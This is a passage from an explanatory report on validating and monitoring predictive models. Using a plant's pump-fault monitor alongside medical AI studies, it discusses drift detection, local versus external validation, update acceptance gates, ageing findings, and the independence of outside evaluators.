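| 90% | 13% of years | 4% of years |
| 80% | 59% | 37% |
| 70% | 89% | 76% |
| 60% | 98% | 95% |

With the stricter rule, the plant detects a decline sooner but withdraws a good monitor about once every eight years. If the plant checked the last 20 faults after each new fault instead of once a year, both rules would trigger more often. Misses include breakdowns without an alarm and damage found at overhauls.

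Feng and colleagues use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which keeps a running total of the evidence that performance has declined and raises a warning when the total passes a limit. Their version accounts for treatments that change the outcome. They also use simulations to examine how trusting a model too much can delay discovering that it has deteriorated.

The plant can detect some problems with the monitor before any pump breaks down. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate should raise about ten false alarms when it checks 980 healthy pumps, so 25 would strongly suggest that something had changed, perhaps after a sensor replacement. The plant can also track missing readings and the share of pumps running at speeds or loads outside the range covered by the earlier tests.

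There is little evidence on how well such programmes work. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 eligible studies of medical AI after development, and few of them monitored systems in live use. It concluded that monitoring leads to action more readily when someone is responsible for correcting the problems it finds. At the plant, a named engineer should have the authority to switch the monitor off, and the crew should keep up enough of its usual inspections to manage without the monitor.

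### One outside test or repeated local tests

Medical researchers disagree about how much weight to give external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a different place, time or population than the data used to build it. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that hospitals should test a model on their own patients before using it and at regular intervals afterwards. Youssef and colleagues say researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, even if the patients differ from those the model will serve. Many models also use information about how a hospital works, such as which tests staff order. Youssef and colleagues would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients, care and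 record-keeping differ so much between those cities.

*TRIAGE* (2026) calls external validation in high-stakes settings "a primary safety requirement". It warns that a model tested at one hospital may rely on that hospital's scanners or coding habits, and recommends reporting results separately for each site.

Van Calster and colleagues give an example of this weakness, a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases with similar patient characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the cases by factors such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, little better than chance. A hospital that kept testing the model locally could get good results until it bought a new scanner. Testing at other hospitals would be more likely to reveal the problem.

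A single outside test measures performance at only one of the many sites where a model might be used. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting COVID-19 deaths that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87.

Results also change over time. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, ranked patients about equally well throughout an 11-year study in Great Britain and Ireland. A hospital that checked only the AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed the growing error in the predicted death rates. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted an average death rate of 5.6%, and the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end it predicted 7.6%, but the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%.

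The two sides agree more than their titles suggest, since both support local testing. Van Calster and colleagues recommend studying a model at many sites and testing it locally before installation. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) suggests matching the tests to the planned use. A model for one hospital would need local tests first, and one for many hospitals would also need outside tests.

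In industry too, results from other plants can help an operator decide which monitor to try, and a local test can show whether to keep it. A company buying for 50 plants needs results from several of them. Local testing is harder for a single plant than for a large hospital, because 20 faults a year provide few test cases. But engineers can open a pump and look at the bearing, which is often a more certain check than doctors have for a diagnosis.

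An operator should also ask what a vendor means by "validated". *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) notes that people use the word inconsistently and may wrongly take it as approval for use.

### Updates and ageing results

Each software update creates a monitor that the plant has not tested. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often an apparent improvement disappears on new data, using 76 real datasets and clinical tasks as well as simulated ones. Under the simplest rule, a developer accepts any update that scores higher on the validation data, even if the developer used those data to choose it. Across five collections of tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates performed the same as or worse than the old model on separate data. That share was 38% to 64% when the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, and at most 4% when the gain was above two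 points.

Sunaryono's acceptance gate works as follows:

1. Divide the validation data into three parts.
2. Choose the best update on two parts and compare it with the current model on the third, then rotate until each part has served for the comparison.
3. Combine the comparisons and resample them 20,000 times to see how much the gain varies.
4. Accept an update only if at least about 95% of the resampled gains exceed a margin of half a percentage point.

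With the gate, at most 1.7% of accepted updates were false improvements. Simpler rules that also used separate data to choose and judge updates had rates of 0% to 3%, so this separation probably accounts for much of the benefit. The gate can also reject small but real improvements. In the clinical collection, none of the accepted updates was a false improvement, but that result came from a repeat with more trials after an earlier run had failed one of its preset checks.

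The gate typically used 1,800 labelled cases, and the data for the final check came from the same source. That check therefore does not show whether an update will work at a new site, and the plant has too few faults to copy the method directly. Suppose the old version of the monitor caught 90 of the 100 faults in the plant's archive and the new one catches 92, catching five that the old one missed and missing three that it caught. Only those eight faults distinguish the two versions, and if the versions were equally good, the new one would catch at least five of the eight by chance 36% of the time. The plant can still use the archive to rule out a large decline, then run both versions side by side before switching. It should add recent faults to the archive each year and keep the old version available.

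Published findings also go out of date, and not always because performance gets worse. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a claim as expired if a trend fitted across the models showed that a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026.

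| Result of the retest | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Expired | 44% |
| Weakened | 34% |
| Persisted | 16% |
| Strengthened | 6% |

Most of the expired claims described errors that newer models no longer make. In a 2023 study, for example, 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake, but recent models rarely invent them. An operator who rejected a language model because of an old study might be underestimating the current version. But an old score for a pump monitor that nobody has updated is more likely to be too high, because the software stays the same while the pumps wear and the sensors change.

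### Who pays, who picks the data and who may publish

An outside tester can still depend on the vendor. Under AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about leading AI developers, the developer should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. The evaluator should also keep full editorial control.

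Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the forum's more detailed guidelines leave gaps. They do not cover an evaluator's recent employment at the company or a pending job offer. Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and an evaluator may soften a report to be invited back. Public funding does not remove every pressure either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

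Who controls the data matters as much as who pays for the validation, because a vendor can send even an honest laboratory only the cleanest recordings. The IIHS study of driverless cars used an independent method but still depended on Waymo for the mileage. At the plant, the validator should choose both the pumps and the dates at random, using the full equipment list, and the plant should keep the raw alarms.

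If a vendor can block unfavourable reports, other buyers will see only the better results, even if every test was fair. A plant can reserve the right to share its report with other operators, and can pay the validator the same fee whatever the result. The manager who chose the monitor may also want it to succeed, so someone else should decide whether it passed.

Arrangements at two AI companies give outside evaluators access with limits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the arrangement will provide meaningful oversight. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, each for a set scope of work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI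 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive had promised. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests that access does not guarantee useful results.

### Cost, secrecy and unfair tests

Testing can cost more than the validator's fee, because a plant gives up the benefits of a good monitor during a shadow trial. In two cases from the earlier savings table, the monitor either saves $600,200 a year or loses $108,000. Suppose the vendor offers a free six-month trial before a five-year contract that the plant can't cancel. The trial costs the plant about $300,000 in savings if the monitor is good, but avoids a $540,000 loss if it reveals that the monitor is bad. The trial is worthwhile only if the chance of a bad monitor is above about 36%.

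A three-month trial lowers that to about 22% and would probably be long enough here, because the bad monitor's 20% false-positive rate would produce about 200 alarms at the first check instead of about 30. Measuring the detection rate would take far longer. An operator can reduce the cost by first testing the monitor on past data, or by negotiating the right to cancel.

Vendors may object that outside tests expose trade secrets. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) also recognises this risk and suggests that evaluators can reduce it by using a system through an interface that hides its internal workings. Evaluators could test a pump monitor this way on a locked computer at the plant, feeding in recordings and observing the alarms.

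The validator has to keep its test recordings secret from the vendor as well. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that both sides need protection. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes one approach that Google DeepMind has begun testing, which uses cryptographically secure environments. Too much secrecy can weaken a test, though. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators often get too little access, information and time to be rigorous.

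An outside test can also be unfair to the vendor if the tester chooses an unsuitable threshold or skips the recommended tuning, as Epic said of the Michigan study of its sepsis model. To avoid this dispute, the plant can let the vendor set up the monitor on a separate group of pumps, agree with the vendor in writing on the threshold and scoring rules, and allow no changes once the test begins.
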